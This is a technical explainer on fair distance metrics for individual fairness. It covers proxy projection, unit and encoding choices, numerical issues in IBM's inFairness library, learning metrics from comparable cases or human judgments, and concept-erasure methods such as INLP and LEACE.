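| Unit for hours | Coefficient in w | Husband and wife | One SD of education | 12-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Hours | 1/12 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Share of the week | 14 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Rescaling a column to larger values shrinks its coefficient, so w turns away from that column while differences between people turn towards it. When work time is measured in hours, it dominates the metric, because a 12-hour gap counts twelve times as much as a standard deviation of education. The projection still seems to work very well, because w is almost parallel to the husband-wife difference. When work time is measured as a share of the week, w points almost entirely along the hours column, so the projection erases hours and hardly changes the husband-wife difference.

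If the models were fitted with an L2 penalty, they would no longer make quite the same predictions, because the penalty is much larger on a coefficient of 14 than on one of 1/12.

Standardising the columns sets their scales by convention, so that a difference of one standard deviation in any column counts as 1 before the projection. Yurochkin and colleagues standardise five columns of Adult, namely age, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and a numerical code for education. They drop a second column that records education as a category, which prevents a difference in schooling from counting twice in the distance. The means and standard deviations should come from one reference data set and stay fixed, because recomputing them on new data would change the distance between the same two people.

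Standardising treats each column separately. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how columns vary together, in a method for auditing decisions where location is tied to both protected attributes and merit. The method first subtracts from each feature the part that location explains in a spatial model. It then measures Mahalanobis distance on what remains, using the inverse of the covariance matrix, which holds the features' variances and covariances. Multiplying a column by 12 doesn't change this distance, because the covariance matrix changes to match.

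Using a covariance matrix after the projection would not make the projection method independent of units, because the choice of units has by then already determined which pairs are at distance 0. With hours in standard deviations, the husband at distance 0 from a wife works six hours more than she does. With plain hours, he works two and a half minutes more. The modeler would have to rescale first, so that all columns have variance 1 and no correlation, and project afterwards. In a table without protected columns, with covariance matrix C and a single proxy w, this gives

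d² = zᵀC⁻¹z − (w · z)² / (wᵀCw)

Neither term changes with the units. However, C must have an inverse, so Jafta and colleagues require more people than features and no column that is an exact combination of others. A full set of one-hot columns breaks that rule because the columns always add up to 1. The formula also involves a judgement about similarity. If income and debt usually rise together, two applicants count as closer when the one with more income also has more debt than when that applicant has less debt by the same amount. Ordinary standardisation seems easier to explain to the people affected, which is a good reason to prefer it unless the columns are strongly correlated.

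A distance such as 0.47 is also hard to interpret without a reference point. Zhao and Ng treat two people as comparable if the distance between them is within a chosen threshold. They warn that a low threshold leaves many people without neighbours, while a high one links people who are not meaningfully similar. Jafta and colleagues instead make comparability decrease smoothly with distance, at a rate set by a percentile of all pairwise distances.

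### One-hot columns

One-hot encoding puts any two categories of a feature √2 apart, while the two values of a binary attribute stored in a single column are only 1 apart. One-hot encoding also discards any order among the categories. German credit records savings in bands, so under the one-hot encoding of Vargo and colleagues the lowest band is as far from the next as from the highest. Some other analyses convert such ordered categories to integers, which restores the order but assumes equal steps between them.

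Standardising the one-hot columns as well would give categorical features far too much weight. The squared difference between two randomly chosen people averages 2 for any standardised column, so an occupation feature with ten categories would contribute 20, while education, a single column, would contribute only 2. Rare categories would have an especially large effect, because a column that is 1 for one person in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and belonging to that category would count as ten standard deviations. If the occupation columns are left as zeros and ones, together they contribute less than 2 on average.

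*Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) calls the fully standardised encoding the "naive approach" and compares it with several alternatives. One, Gower's distance, divides each numerical difference by the variable's range and counts every mismatch between categories equally. Others rescale the variables to make their contributions comparable. A modeler can use such weights in the projection method, but has to apply them before fitting the proxy, for the same reason that units matter.

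### When the inverse fails

The formula for P requires AᵀA to be invertible, and it isn't if one column of A is a linear combination of the others. The softmax model that Yurochkin and colleagues use for attributes with several classes has this problem whenever the fit includes an L2 penalty, because its coefficient vectors then sum to zero. For the vectors (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), AᵀA has rows (5, −4, −1), (−4, 5, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Each row sums to 0, so AᵀA has no inverse, although the vectors still span a well-defined plane.

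A column of zeros causes the same failure, and an L1 penalty can produce one by setting every coefficient of a proxy to 0. inFairness fits its proxies with the Python library scikit-learn. scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.l1_min_c* returns a value of C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, above which at least one coefficient is certain to differ from 0. inFairness leaves C at its default of 1, where all-zero proxies should be rare. With 1,000 people split evenly between two groups, an all-zero proxy would require every standardised column to have a correlation with the attribute below about 0.002. Very small samples are more at risk. inFairness has no option for adjusting the penalty. A request for one from August 2022 was still listed as open in IBM's *Issues* in May 2024, and the latest release was in April 2023, according to piwheels' *inFairness*.

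An all-zero proxy is harmless in principle, since there is nothing to project out, but it leaves AᵀA without an inverse. inFairness inverts AᵀA with a function from PyTorch, a machine learning library, which then stops with an error.

Columns that are almost dependent are more dangerous, because the program may not stop with an error. Suppose someone one-hot encodes gender as a "male" and a "female" column and declares both protected. inFairness accepts this and fits a proxy for each. The two proxies should be exact opposites, but fitting programs stop when they are close enough to the best solution. If one proxy is (2, −2, 0, 1) for husband, wife, education and hours, the other might be (−2, 2, 0.001, −1). Their sum is (0, 0, 0.001, 0), so the two proxies also span the education direction. An exact projection then removes education from the metric entirely, which makes a school dropout and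 a professor comparable.

Forming AᵀA makes such cases harder to handle because it squares the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Singular values measure how far the columns of a matrix spread in different perpendicular directions, and a value near 0 means that one column is almost a combination of the others. For these two proxies, the ratio is about 6,000 in A and 36 million in AᵀA, which exceeds the seven-digit precision PyTorch uses by default. The computed projection may then be wrong in unpredictable ways.

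Working with A directly is safer. A QR factorisation replaces the columns of A with perpendicular columns of length 1, which form a matrix Q, and then P = QQᵀ. Yurochkin and colleagues use QR in their algorithm for learning directions from comparable people. The modeler must still check the rank, meaning the number of independent columns, because an ordinary QR routine adds arbitrary directions to Q when columns are dependent. A singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the singular values, so the modeler can discard directions whose values fall below a tolerance. The function orth in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, does this, returning only as many columns as the effective rank, and it also handles columns of zeros.

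The default tolerance guards only against rounding error, so it would keep the accidental education direction. The developers of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, suggest a tolerance near the data's uncertainty when that exceeds rounding error, as it clearly does for fitted coefficients. A relative tolerance of 0.001 would treat the male and female proxies as one direction. It could also discard a genuine proxy whose coefficients are small, so the modeler should first drop columns of zeros and scale the others to length 1.

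### The distance in inFairness

IBM's *Source code for inFairness.distances.sensitive_subspace_dist* documents the projection as I − A(AAᵀ)⁻¹Aᵀ, with the directions as the columns of A. That formula is wrong. In the six-feature example, A is six by three, so AAᵀ is a six-by-six matrix of rank 3 and has no inverse. Even if it had one, A could not be multiplied by it because their sizes don't match. The program correctly inverts AᵀA. The documentation probably mixes up two conventions, since AAᵀ would be the matrix to invert if the directions were the rows of A.

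The library returns the squared distance. IBM's *Source code for inFairness.distances.mahalanobis_distance* computes the quadratic form without taking a square root, and the documented formula has no square root either. In the worked example, inFairness therefore puts the husband and wife 0.22 apart instead of 0.47, and a standard deviation of hours counts as 0.89 instead of 0.94. With the proxy (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 2), the husband and wife are 1.33 apart instead of 1.15. A user who wants to treat everyone within a distance of 0.5 as comparable has to set the threshold at 0.25.

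Squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. If three people's education is 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above average, the squared distance between the first and third is 4, which is more than the 1 + 1 obtained by going through the second. Squared distances are also unsuitable for the inequality of Dwork and colleagues, which limits the gap between two outcomes to L times the distance. If we divide one standard deviation of education into 100 equal steps, the outcome can change by at most L/10,000 per step, and so by at most L/100 in total. Finer steps push this limit towards 0, so a model that satisfied the condition at every level of education could not respond to education at all.

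Squaring is intentional in training, where Yurochkin and colleagues and Vargo and colleagues both define the cost of moving from one person to another as the squared fair distance. Their papers are not entirely consistent, though. The main text of *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* equates the squared distance with the square root of the quadratic form, while the appendix omits the root. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* uses squared distances in its basic algorithm and plain distances in the version for large data sets. Anyone who copies a tolerance from these papers into inFairness should first check whether it refers to the squared or the plain distance.

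## Learning the directions from groups of comparable cases

Fitting a proxy direction by regression requires records of the protected attribute, and many data sets have none. For example, a program that scores the sentiment of customer reviews usually has no labels linking the names in them to race or gender. Still, most people would agree that a review shouldn't count as more negative because it mentions Jamal instead of Greg. People can often list items that a model should treat alike without saying which protected attributes distinguish them, and such a list is enough to estimate the directions the metric should ignore.

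### The factor model

Mukherjee and colleagues named their method for doing this FACE, short for Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings. Yurochkin and colleagues had published an earlier version. Both build on the statistical model that Bower and colleagues adapted from genetics. In symbols, the model is

φ = Au + Bv + ε

Here φ is the feature vector of one item, u lists its protected attributes, v lists the attributes relevant to the task, and ε is noise. The matrices A and B turn attributes into features. Only φ is known. The columns of A span the protected subspace, so the aim is to recover that span without observing u.

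Comparable items have roughly the same v. Subtracting the group's average from each member therefore cancels Bv and leaves only protected differences and noise. FACE uses this in four steps:

1. Subtract from each feature vector the average of its group.
2. Stack the results from all groups into one table and compute its singular value decomposition.
3. Keep the k directions with the largest singular values as the protected subspace.
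4. Project these directions out and measure the distance in what remains.

Suppose one group contains the points (1, 2) and (2.6, 3.2), and another contains (4, 0) and (4.8, 0.6). Subtracting each group's mean gives ±(0.8, 0.6) for the first group and ±(0.4, 0.3) for the second. All four vectors are multiples of (0.8, 0.6), so k = 1 is enough. After that direction is projected out, the distance between members of the same group is 0, and the distance between the two groups is 3.4.

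Centring is easy to get wrong. IBM's inFairness library centres the data if the user passes a list of groups, but not if the user passes a single group as one table. For example, two names at (3, 1) and (3, −1) differ only vertically. Without centring, the leading direction is horizontal, because both points lie far to the right of the origin, and removing it leaves the names 2 apart. With centring, the leading direction is vertical, and removing it reduces the distance to 0. Passing the single group as a list of length one avoids the problem.

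FACE can only find directions along which the members of a group vary. A list of men's names from several ethnic groups may reveal an ethnic direction, but it contains little information about gender. But a varied list can reveal directions that nobody would have thought to specify, such as the age or social class that a first name suggests.

### How far off the estimate can be

Let S be the matrix I − P for the true protected subspace and Ŝ the estimate from n comparable pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues proved a bound that has the following form, with high probability:

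‖Ŝ − S‖ ≤ b + C/√n

The left side is the largest factor by which Ŝ − S can multiply a vector's length. If it is 0.1, the squared fair distance between two people is wrong by at most a tenth of their squared ordinary distance.

The term C/√n is the estimation error, which halves when the number of pairs quadruples. C is larger when there are many features or when the weakest protected direction barely stands out from the noise. The term b is a bias that grows when members of a group also differ in relevant ways, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

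A two-dimensional example shows where the bias comes from. Let the true protected direction be (1, 0), with a variance of 1 within the groups. Suppose group members also differ in a relevant attribute that acts along (0.6, 0.8), with a variance of 0.25. Even with unlimited data, the leading direction is about 7 degrees away from (1, 0), which gives an error of 0.13. If the relevant attribute varies as much as the protected one, the angle is about 27 degrees and the error is 0.45. If it varies much more, FACE will mostly remove the relevant attribute.

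A few groups whose members are interchangeable seem better than many groups whose members are only loosely comparable. First names are a nearly ideal group for scoring sentiment. "People who applied for the same job" would be a poor group for a hiring model, because applicants differ in the skills the model is supposed to measure.

### How many directions to remove

Neither FACE nor IBM's routine chooses k, the number of directions to project out. The data limit how large k can be, since a group of m items varies in at most m − 1 directions after centring, so ten pairs can supply at most ten directions. If k is too small, comparable items remain far apart, but if it is too large, the later directions contain mostly noise or relevant differences, and the metric loses information it should keep. In a 300-dimensional word embedding, projecting out 50 directions removes on average a sixth of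 a random vector's squared length, which is tolerable, while projecting out 250 would remove five sixths.

A sharp drop in the singular values would suggest where to set k. Names probably show no such drop, because they differ in many small ways, including the period, language and famous people they bring to mind. The modeler can check more directly by leaving some comparable items out of the fit, then raising k until the distances between those items are no longer shrinking much faster than the distances between items that should stay apart.

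### The name-sentiment experiment

Yurochkin and colleagues tested the approach on a classifier that labels words as positive, such as "smart", or negative, such as "anxiety". The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and it took each word as a 300-dimensional vector from GloVe, a widely used word embedding. It labelled 95 per cent of unseen words correctly. The researchers then gave it personal names, which should all receive the same score.

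The test used 94 names from a list by Caliskan and colleagues. Of these, 49 are typical of white Americans and 45 of African Americans; 48 are female and 46 are male. A name's score is the network's output for "positive" minus its output for "negative", which equals the logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to "positive". The race gap is the difference between the average scores of the white and African-American names, and the gender gap is the same difference between the female and male names. A further test compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors.

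To learn the directions, Yurochkin and colleagues took a list of popular baby names in New York City, treated all the names as one comparable group and kept the top 50 singular vectors. They used no information about anyone's race or gender. They report that the list has 11,000 names, but Mukherjee and colleagues report 1,200. The larger number is probably the number of rows, since the city lists a name separately for each year, sex and ethnic group. Only 32 of the 94 test names are on the list, so the metric was learned without most of the test names.

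| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Gender debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Robust training with Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projection preprocessing, 50 directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, 50 directions | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
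| SenSR, 94 test names as directions | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The numbers are averages over ten random splits of the data. The scores are logarithms of odds, so a race gap of 7.01 means that the odds of being positive that the ordinary network gave a typical white name were about 1,100 times those it gave a typical African-American name. Projection preprocessing, which projects the data and then trains an ordinary model, reduced that factor to 2.7. SenSR, a training method that penalises a model for doing badly on inputs comparable to its training examples, reduced it to 1.35. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

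The 50 directions capture much of what separates one name from another, but not all of it, since projection preprocessing still left an average race gap of 1.00. The gap also varied widely, with a reported spread of ±0.56. On gender and cuisine, projection preprocessing did slightly worse than robust training with Euclidean distance, which protects a model against small changes in every direction and uses no list of names. So the metric seems to help most when it is also used in training. The older debiasing method barely changed the race gap, as expected, because it removes only gender.

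The last row of the table shows a variant that used the vectors of the 94 test names as the protected directions. Yurochkin and colleagues present this as a way to use expert knowledge, where an expert supplies the words that deserve equal treatment. The race gap fell to 0.11, but this is close to testing on the training data, because those same 94 names are at distance 0 from one another under this metric. The cuisine gap was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the directions learned from baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness overfitting and warn that expert knowledge can be too specific to generalise.

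The two sentences differ in one word out of five, so the vectors that enter the network differ by only a fifth of the difference between "Italian" and "Mexican". A metric that ignores 94 particular names won't necessarily ignore that difference. The leading directions from a longer list are more likely to contain something general about ethnicity that also applies to food. One pair of sentences is weak evidence for this, though, and Yurochkin and colleagues themselves call for better data sets and procedures for checking whether fairness generalises.

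As a broader check, Mukherjee and colleagues ran word-association tests, which measure whether one set of words, such as white names, lies closer to pleasant words than another set, such as African-American names. They repeated the tests using the learned metric to measure similarity. FACE with 50 directions removed five of the seven associations they considered unwanted. This is encouraging for directions learned only from a list of names, but a classifier trained on the same embedding could still learn an association that was removed from the metric.

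### Yes-or-no judgments about pairs

Loan applicants and defendants do not come in ready-made groups like names, so somebody has to judge who is comparable to whom. Mukherjee and colleagues' other method, EXPLORE, learns from such judgments. IBM's *inFairness.distances.explore_distance module*, which implements it, expects pairs of items with a label of 1 if a person considers the two comparable and 0 if not. EXPLORE models the probability of a 1 as

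P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + e^(d²)), where d² = (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ S (φ₁ − φ₂)

The probability is 1 when d² is 0, about 0.54 when d² is 1, and about 0.09 when d² is 3. Fitting means choosing the positive semidefinite matrix S that makes the recorded labels most probable.

FACE needs only positive examples, but EXPLORE also needs negative ones. If every label were 1, the best fit would be S = 0, which makes everyone comparable to everyone else. EXPLORE can, however, learn how much each difference should count, whereas FACE either ignores a direction or counts it in full. Learning this takes a lot of data, because a symmetric matrix for 300 features has 45,150 separate entries.

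Mukherjee and colleagues used EXPLORE to learn the Adult metric that they corrected by projecting out a gender proxy. Their correction suggests that labelled pairs alone may leave proxies in the metric. If the labels depend on a proxy, whether people or a rule produced them, EXPLORE will learn a metric that depends on it too.

### Ratings of individuals

Organisations rarely record which people someone considered comparable, but many have ratings of individuals. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a metric from such ratings. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, on a five-point scale, and decided whether each should get bail. Two defendants counted as similar if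 their ratings were similar.

The researchers fitted three kinds of Mahalanobis distance to the ratings of 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned distances were only slightly better than Euclidean distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours. They did clearly better on triplet questions, such as whether defendant a is more similar to b than to c. In a separate test on the COMPAS tool's own scores, the researchers report that their metric beat Euclidean distance "by a large margin", but the improvement looks smaller than that. The share of violated triplets fell from 0.40 to 0.38 in one setting and from 0.31 to 0.29 in another, with spreads of around 0.03 to 0.06.

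A more basic objection is that participants rated risk, not fairness. They saw the defendants' demographic details, so any prejudice in their ratings would have entered the metric. They also earned a bonus for bail decisions that matched what the defendants later did, which rewarded accurate prediction even on unacceptable grounds. Participants disagreed widely as well. Of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76.5 per cent and others to none. Ratings are often much easier to obtain than comparisons, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a metric learned from ratings seems acceptable only if the modeler would also trust the raters to make the decision.

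### Comparisons and numerical distances

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes access to an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task well enough to recognise who is similar to whom but may be unable to explain why. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as "is a closer to b or to c?", and a few hard ones, such as "how far apart are a and b?". Ilvento assumes nothing about the form of the metric apart from a condition for extending the results to new people, so it need not be a Mahalanobis distance or even depend on recorded features.

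The method rests on the observation that individual fairness is safe as long as the metric never overestimates a distance. A model that satisfies the inequality for smaller distances also satisfies it for the true ones. Choose one person r as a reference point. By the triangle inequality,

|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y)

so the difference between two people's distances from r is a safe estimate of the distance between them. If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.7 from r, then x and y are at least 0.4 apart. To find all distances from r, the arbiter first sorts everyone by closeness to r, using only easy questions, and then gives numerical distances at selected points in the sorted list. For N people this takes on the order of N log N easy questions, and far fewer hard ones. For 1,000 people, that means roughly 10,000 comparisons instead of numerical distances for 499,500 pairs.

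The estimate can be much too low, because two people who are equally far from r get distance 0, however different they are. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several reference people and takes the largest estimate for each pair, which is still safe. Setting every distance to 0 would also be safe, but it would force a model to treat everyone identically. For this reason, Ilvento also proves conditions under which randomly chosen reference people preserve a good part of the true distances.

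The basic version requires an arbiter whose judgments never change or contradict each other, and if there are several arbiters, they must all agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numerical answers and lets the arbiter declare a comparison too close to call. Agreement among arbiters looks like the hardest assumption to meet, given that Wang and colleagues' participants disagreed with one another.

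Olson and colleagues drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes. They assume that an expert who compares i with j and k answers "j" with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the expert picks the closer person 88 per cent of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert picks each person half the time. The mistakes are useful because they determine the scale of the metric. Perfectly consistent comparisons would show only the order of the distances, which is why Ilvento also needs some numerical answers.

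Their algorithm makes a rough first estimate of the Mahalanobis matrix and then improves it by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps to fit the answers better. They proved that the error shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. In tests on synthetic data and real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes, models trained to be fair under the estimated metric were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences below 1 per cent.

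However, the "true" metrics in these tests were random matrices, and a computer generated the experts' answers. The synthetic data had 120 people, and the algorithm received each possible triplet with probability one half. That is at least 420,000 answers, even if swapping j and k does not count as a new question. Wang and colleagues' participants spent about 20 seconds on each defendant, and at that speed 420,000 answers would take more than 2,300 hours. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that the method would be practical for a hospital or a bank.

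FACE takes the least work and gives the result that is easiest to inspect when a task has an obvious list of interchangeable items. EXPLORE is more suitable when reviewers can label pairs as either comparable or not comparable, and when some differences should count only partly. Expert comparisons make most sense when similarity depends on professional knowledge that nobody can put into a list, as in medicine, and when the population is small or the stakes justify the expense.

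### Using language models

Language models can reduce the work of collecting judgments by proposing comparable cases for people to check. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, did this for classifiers that detect toxic comments. They rewrote comments to mention a different demographic group, using word lists, a model trained to change the style of a text, and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Crowdworkers then judged whether the original and rewritten comments deserved the same treatment, and agreed that they did for more than 75 per cent of the pairs.

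The remaining pairs show why human checks matter. Replacing "old" with "gay" in "I don't like this movie. It is so old" turns a harmless complaint into an insult, so the two sentences should not get the same toxicity score. A Mahalanobis distance can't easily handle such cases, because it depends only on the difference between two feature vectors. If a sentence is represented by the average of its word vectors, swapping one word for another produces the same difference in every sentence of the same length, so the metric can't ignore the swap in one of them and count it in another. Dorner and colleagues criticise the metrics of Mukherjee and colleagues for this kind of limited expressive power. They also think that asking Ilvento's N log N questions may be infeasible in practice.

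Their alternative is to train BERT, a smaller language model, to read both sentences together and predict the crowdworkers' verdict. To reduce the number of labels needed, they ask people in each round about the 1,000 pairs on which the classifier is least certain. The resulting yes-or-no similarity function takes context into account, but it has no directions to inspect or project out. Where context matters less, one could also give the approved pairs to FACE.

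Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, go further and put the fairness condition into the prompt. They paired each of 1,273 medical exam questions with the most similar other question, and told the language model Qwen3-14B to give similar cases similar scores and to rely on clinical facts instead of attributes such as age or race. Accuracy was 84 per cent, up from 68 per cent when the model answered one question at a time. But they measured similarity by the cosine similarity of text embeddings, which does not ignore protected attributes, and they tested only accuracy. The model may have benefited from seeing a related question, or from the extra review it got when its answers to the same question disagreed. The method may be useful for improving exam scores, but the result is not yet evidence that a prompt can replace a fair metric.

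## How much protected information the projection leaves behind

If the residual space still contains information about gender, the fair metric still measures a distance between men and women, and a model can treat them differently without violating individual fairness. Projecting out a proxy direction only stops the linear model that the direction came from from predicting gender. A new linear model fitted to the projected data can often still predict gender fairly well.

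### Why one classifier's direction is not enough

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same average income, but the first group spends more. Both features are measured in standard deviations within a group, so each has variance 1 there. The spending gap is 2, so the group averages for (spending, income) differ by (2, 0). Within each group, both features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their correlation is 0.6, because people with higher incomes tend to spend more.

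Spending alone identifies the right group for 84 per cent of people. Income alone is useless, but it helps when combined with spending. Someone who spends a lot on a low income is more likely to belong to the first group than someone who spends the same amount on a high income. The best linear rule compares a person's spending with the amount expected for their income, which is 0.6 times that income. Given enough data, logistic regression finds this rule, and its coefficients point along (1, −0.6), or equivalently (5, −3).

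How well a direction separates the groups depends on D, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within a group, both measured along that direction. The best cut-off identifies the group correctly with probability Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Direction removed | Best remaining direction | Gap | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
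| None | (5, −3) | 10 | 4 | 89% |
| (5, −3), the classifier's coefficients | (3, 5) | 6 | 7.2 | 66% |
| (1, 0), the difference between the averages | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Removing the classifier's direction therefore leaves much of the information about the group, while removing the difference between the averages leaves none. A second round of fitting and removal would take away (3, 5) too, deleting the whole plane, including income, which is the same on average in both groups.

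The choice of direction to remove also determines who counts as similar. If we remove (5, −3), two people with the same income whose spending differs by the typical gap of 2 are still 1.03 apart, but two people are at distance 0 if one spends 1 more and earns 0.6 less than the other. Removing (1, 0) is more sensible because it ignores the spending gap and counts income in full.

The size of the leak, like the projection itself, depends on units. Standardising over the two groups combined, as the fair metric normally does, divides the spending column by √2 and lowers the figure from 66 per cent to 60. Removing the difference between the group averages gives 50 per cent with or without standardising.

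### Weights and patterns

A classifier's weights specify how to combine features to detect an attribute. They don't describe how the attribute shifts the features, and that shift is what we want to remove. Neuroscientists faced the same distinction when they used classifiers to find which parts of the brain respond to a task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the example of two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Anyone who read those weights as a map of the brain would conclude that the signal is equally strong at both sensors, although the second doesn't record it.

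In the spending example, income corresponds to the second sensor. It has a sizeable weight because it cancels variation in spending that is unrelated to the group.

Haufe and colleagues contrast the weights with what they call the activation pattern. In their model, the features are a pattern a multiplied by the attribute, plus noise. For two groups, a is simply the difference between the group averages. One can also recover it from the weights w by multiplying them by the features' covariance matrix C, up to a scale factor that does not matter for a projection. Over both groups together, C has rows (2, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), where the first variance is 2 because the gap between the groups adds 1. This gives

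Cw = (2 × 5 − 0.6 × 3, 0.6 × 5 − 1 × 3) = (8.2, 0)

which points along the spending axis, as it should. For an unpenalised least squares fit, this conversion always returns the direction of the mean difference exactly.

The regression penalty also affects how much information remains. If we predict the group by ridge regression, the coefficients point along (1 + λ, −0.6), where λ is the penalty strength α divided by the number of people. After we project out this direction, the group can still be predicted with 66 per cent accuracy when λ is 0, 60 per cent when it is 1, and 52 per cent when it is 9. A heavier penalty turns the weights towards the pattern, so a proxy that predicts the attribute less well can remove more of it. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose α, selects the penalty that predicts best, so it may choose a direction that leaves more behind. There is little reason to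 search for a better α, though, because as the penalty grows the direction approaches the mean difference, which can be computed without a regression.

### Removing everything a linear model can use

One remedy is to repeat the removal, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They fit a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, project out its coefficients, and repeat on the projected data until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the largest group. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the result is an ordinary projection that the metric can use unchanged. For a two-valued attribute, each round adds one dimension to the protected subspace.

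Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on a word embedding, using the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men and the 7,500 most strongly associated with women. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3 per cent after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", left it at 80.7 per cent. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* takes nearly the opposite view, that variation due to protected attributes usually occupies few dimensions because most tasks have few such attributes.

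Later work suggests that INLP needs so many rounds largely because it removes weights instead of patterns. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with mean projection, which projects out the difference between the group averages, as Zhao and Ng's variant does. A single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 10 to 15 rounds that INLP usually needs. INLP improved some other measures of embedding quality more than mean projection alone did, but so did mean projection followed by random projections. This suggests that many of INLP's later rounds remove directions with no particular link to gender.

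*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of an attribute achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average feature vector, which explains why mean projection works. The theorem covers every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss of logistic regression.

The proof in one direction starts from a linear predictor b + w · x. With a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least as large as the loss from giving every member the group's average prediction, b + w · μ, where μ is the group's average feature vector. If μ is the same for all groups, so is the average prediction, and predicting that constant for everyone does at least as well as using the linear predictor.

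For the other direction, suppose two groups have different averages, μ₁ and μ₀. The best constant guess is the first group's share of the population, p. With this guess, the gradient of the log loss with respect to w at w = 0 is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is nonzero. Moving w slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ therefore lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor.

A projection blocks all linear predictors of the protected attribute if and only if it removes every difference between the group averages. It may also remove other directions. A modeler who already has a regression proxy can keep it and add the mean difference to the protected subspace, which then has one more dimension. For a numerical attribute such as age, the direction to remove is the vector of covariances between age and each feature, and the guarantee holds only for squared error.

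LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves this while changing the data as little as possible on average. It rescales the data so that all columns are uncorrelated with variance 1, then projects out the mean difference, then undoes the rescaling. In the spending example, with both features centred on zero, LEACE replaces each person's spending with the amount their income predicts, turning (spending, income) into (0.6 × income, income). The average squared change is 1.64, compared with 2 for mean projection, which sets everyone's spending to the average.

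| What the metric projects out | Directions per two-valued attribute | What it guarantees on the data used to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier's coefficients | 1 | That classifier gives everyone the same score |
| INLP | 1 per round | The last linear classifier tried does no better than guessing the largest group |
| Mean difference | 1 | No linear predictor has a lower convex loss than a constant |
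| LEACE | 1 | The same, with the smallest average change to the data |

If LEACE replaces mean projection in the metric, the same pairs of people have distance 0, and only the weight given to the remaining differences changes. An income gap of 1 has length 1.17 instead of 1, because LEACE adds a predicted spending gap of 0.6. LEACE can therefore move two people further apart than they were in the original data, which an orthogonal projection never does. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE sometimes made the internal values of language models grow without limit, and fixed this by mixing it with an orthogonal projection. For measuring distances, mean projection seems the better default because it is simpler to explain and never increases a distance. LEACE is more attractive when the transformed data will replace the originals in training.

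### Limits of the linear guarantee

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so giving both groups the same average does not always reduce a linear classifier's accuracy to chance. Suppose ten people in one group all have the value 0, while in the other group nine people have the value 1 and one has −9. Both averages are 0, and no linear predictor improves on a constant under squared error or log loss. But a cut-off at 0.5 puts 19 of the 20 people in the right group. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers can distort mean projection. They propose a version based on the Tukey median, a central point that outliers barely affect, and prove a bound on how well any linear classifier can do afterwards. This version takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Modelers should watch for the problem in columns such as capital gains, where a few people have enormous values.

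The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) shows that the squared gap left between the group averages on new data grows with the ratio of features to people. With 50 features, 1,000 people and two Gaussian groups of equal size, a rough calculation puts the true averages about 0.44 standard deviations apart after the projection. A linear rule using exactly the right direction would then identify a person's group correctly 59 per cent of the time, falling to 51 per cent with 40,000 people. The leak should therefore be small for a data set as large as Adult, but it could be noticeable for German credit.

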